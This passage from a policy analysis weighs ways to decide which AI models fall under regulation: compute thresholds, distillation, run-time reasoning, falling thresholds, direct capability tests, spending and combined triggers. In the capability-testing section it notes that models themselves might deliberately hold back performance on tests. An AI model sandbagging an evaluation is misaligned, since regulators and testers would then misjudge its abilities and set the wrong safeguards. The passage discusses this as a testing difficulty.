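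Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude measure of risk but defend it as a first filter. A developer can calculate it before training starts, a cloud company can verify it without seeing the model, and it spares small companies because large runs are expensive. A developer who uses less compute to evade the threshold usually gets a weaker model. They compare the threshold to environmental rules under which a certain concentration of a pollutant triggers a full risk assessment. Models above the threshold would undergo capability tests, and the results would determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly argues that compute thresholds should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

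The disagreement, then, is about whether compute is good enough for screening. False alarms are tolerable in a first filter because later tests will clear harmless models. Misses are more serious because a model that doesn't trigger the filter won't be tested. Any filter set at 10²⁶ FLOP appears to miss GLM-5.3, and the EU's lower threshold missed R1. Heim and Koessler expected efficiency gains to weaken the link between compute and capability gradually, which leaves time to adjust. They may be right about the leaders, but followers have weakened the link faster by combining efficiency gains with copying.

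### How distillation and run-time reasoning weaken it

Distillation lets a developer train one model with a lot of compute and then transfer much of its ability to a smaller model below the threshold. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* suggests this might not get around the EU's rules, since the Commission can also use benchmarks to classify a model. A recital in the Act also says that the compute total should include compute used to generate synthetic data. That would count some of the compute a developer uses to distill its own model. It would be hard to apply to a developer that copies a competitor's answers through fake accounts, because the competitor's chips generated the answers and the developer has a strong reason to hide the copying.

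Modifying someone else's model takes even less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. A rule that counts only the modifier's own compute would almost never apply to modified models.

Reasoning creates a different problem, because a model can become more capable after training ends. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a training threshold could, with enough compute at run time, match models above it. A model of GPT-4's level could probably not make good use of 100,000 times its normal run-time compute, but even modest gains matter near a threshold. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP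 could perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Counting the extra training doesn't solve this, because turning V3 into R1 took only about 5% of the combined GPU-hours. Counting run-time compute would be more complete, but it depends on what each user does, and nobody can measure it for weights that people run privately. Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin. Regulators could do this easily, but it would also bring in many more harmless models.

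### Lowering the threshold every year

A compute threshold that falls as fast as methods improve would keep covering the same capability. MIRI's proposed agreement relies on such a threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that a panel of experts regularly revise the limits and that regulators have the power to act quickly on its advice.

The panel would have to know how fast methods are improving, which current research cannot tell it with any precision. Suppose again that a capability first costs 10²⁶ FLOP and the threshold starts at 10²⁵. If the panel lowers the threshold threefold a year but efficiency really improves tenfold, the capability escapes after

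log(10) / log(10/3) ≈ 1.9 years

A fixed threshold would have lasted only one year at that rate, so lowering it helps even when the panel is badly wrong. But each reduction brings in more developers with less money, and inspectors have to find smaller clusters. Heim and Koessler point out that the threshold can sometimes fall more slowly, because a capability becomes less dangerous if society gets better at defending against it.

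Fixed thresholds for chips also become less restrictive as training becomes more efficient. The chips that a Chinese company may still rent under BIS's November 2026 rule would take about five months to repeat V3's main training run. If efficiency triples every year, the same chips could train an equally good model in less than two months after one year of improvement.

### Testing capabilities directly

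A rule could instead apply to any model that passes a defined test. This is the most direct response to a known danger, because distillation and better algorithms do not help a developer avoid the rule.

The rule's definition of success would have to specify how many attempts a model gets. K3 completed the simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 22 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

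Testers also need access to the model before its weights are public, and enough skill and computing power to show its full ability. Heim and Koessler warn that small changes in a prompt can alter the results, and that companies or the models themselves might deliberately hold back performance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects tests as the main trigger because no set of tests can cover every possible danger. This objection is good if the aim is to discover unknown dangers, but weak if it is to control a particular known ability.

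K3 shows that a model can be tested before its weights are released. AISI and CAISI published their joint results a week after Moonshot launched the model and about four days before the company was due to release the weights, but they had no authority to make Moonshot wait.

### Regulating the developer

A rule can also apply to a company because of its size or spending, regardless of which models it trains. SB 53 does this in part through its revenue test. A rule based on total spending would cover experiments, unreleased models, distillation and the compute used for reasoning, which a limit on a single training run doesn't capture well.

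A threshold of $500 million in annual compute spending would probably also have covered DeepSeek. The final training runs for V3 and R1 were cheap, but DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips in early 2025, and running that many for a year at $2 an hour each would cost almost $900 million. The same threshold for revenue might not have covered DeepSeek, because a company that gives its models away can have little revenue.

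To enforce such a rule, a government would need audited accounts, a way to add up spending across affiliated companies, and some leverage over foreign developers, such as the ability to exclude their services. The rule would miss a small group that fine-tunes someone else's open model for hacking. A fixed dollar threshold would also become outdated, because the same sum buys more compute each year.

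### Combining triggers

A law with several thresholds can apply when all of them are met or when any one is. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers that exceed both its compute and revenue thresholds, which spares small companies but increases the risk of missing dangerous models. China's draft export rules cover a model that meets any one of three tests. The compute and parameter tests are fixed, while the top-ten test moves with the frontier. K3's parameter count alone would bring it under the rules.

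Meeting any one criterion should be enough to require safety testing, because an unnecessary test does much less harm than missing a dangerous model. Mandatory safeguards or a ban on release are more burdensome, so there is a stronger case for requiring a failed capability test before imposing them.

### Which thresholds suit which aims

If the aim is to stay ahead of a rival state, fast diffusion favours thresholds that move with the frontier. A government that fixes its controls at today's level will soon be restricting models that its rival can match or download. The diffusion rule tied its threshold to open-weight models, which was sensible for this purpose, but it would have needed separate measures for abilities such as hacking, where open models were further behind.

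A moving threshold is again better for early warning, because the leading models usually gain new dangerous capabilities first and a regulator can thoroughly test about 15 models a year. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, has recommended auditing closed models that are stronger than the best open ones to learn what open models will soon be able to do. This gives a warning time equal to the open-weight lag plus any time between the test and the closed model's release.

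If the aim is to keep a known danger from the public, a fixed capability threshold fits best. A moving threshold would stop covering the dangerous capability just as cheaper models gained it, and a fixed compute threshold has already missed some of the models that matter. A low compute threshold could help select models for testing, but the rule would have to apply to whoever publishes the weights, including developers behind the frontier.

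American practice has been closer to the reverse. In August, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the government's voluntary reviews of advanced models exempted open-weight ones, though officials were considering including them. Reviewing only closed models can warn defenders of coming capabilities, but it cannot stop anyone from publishing a model with the same abilities a few months later.
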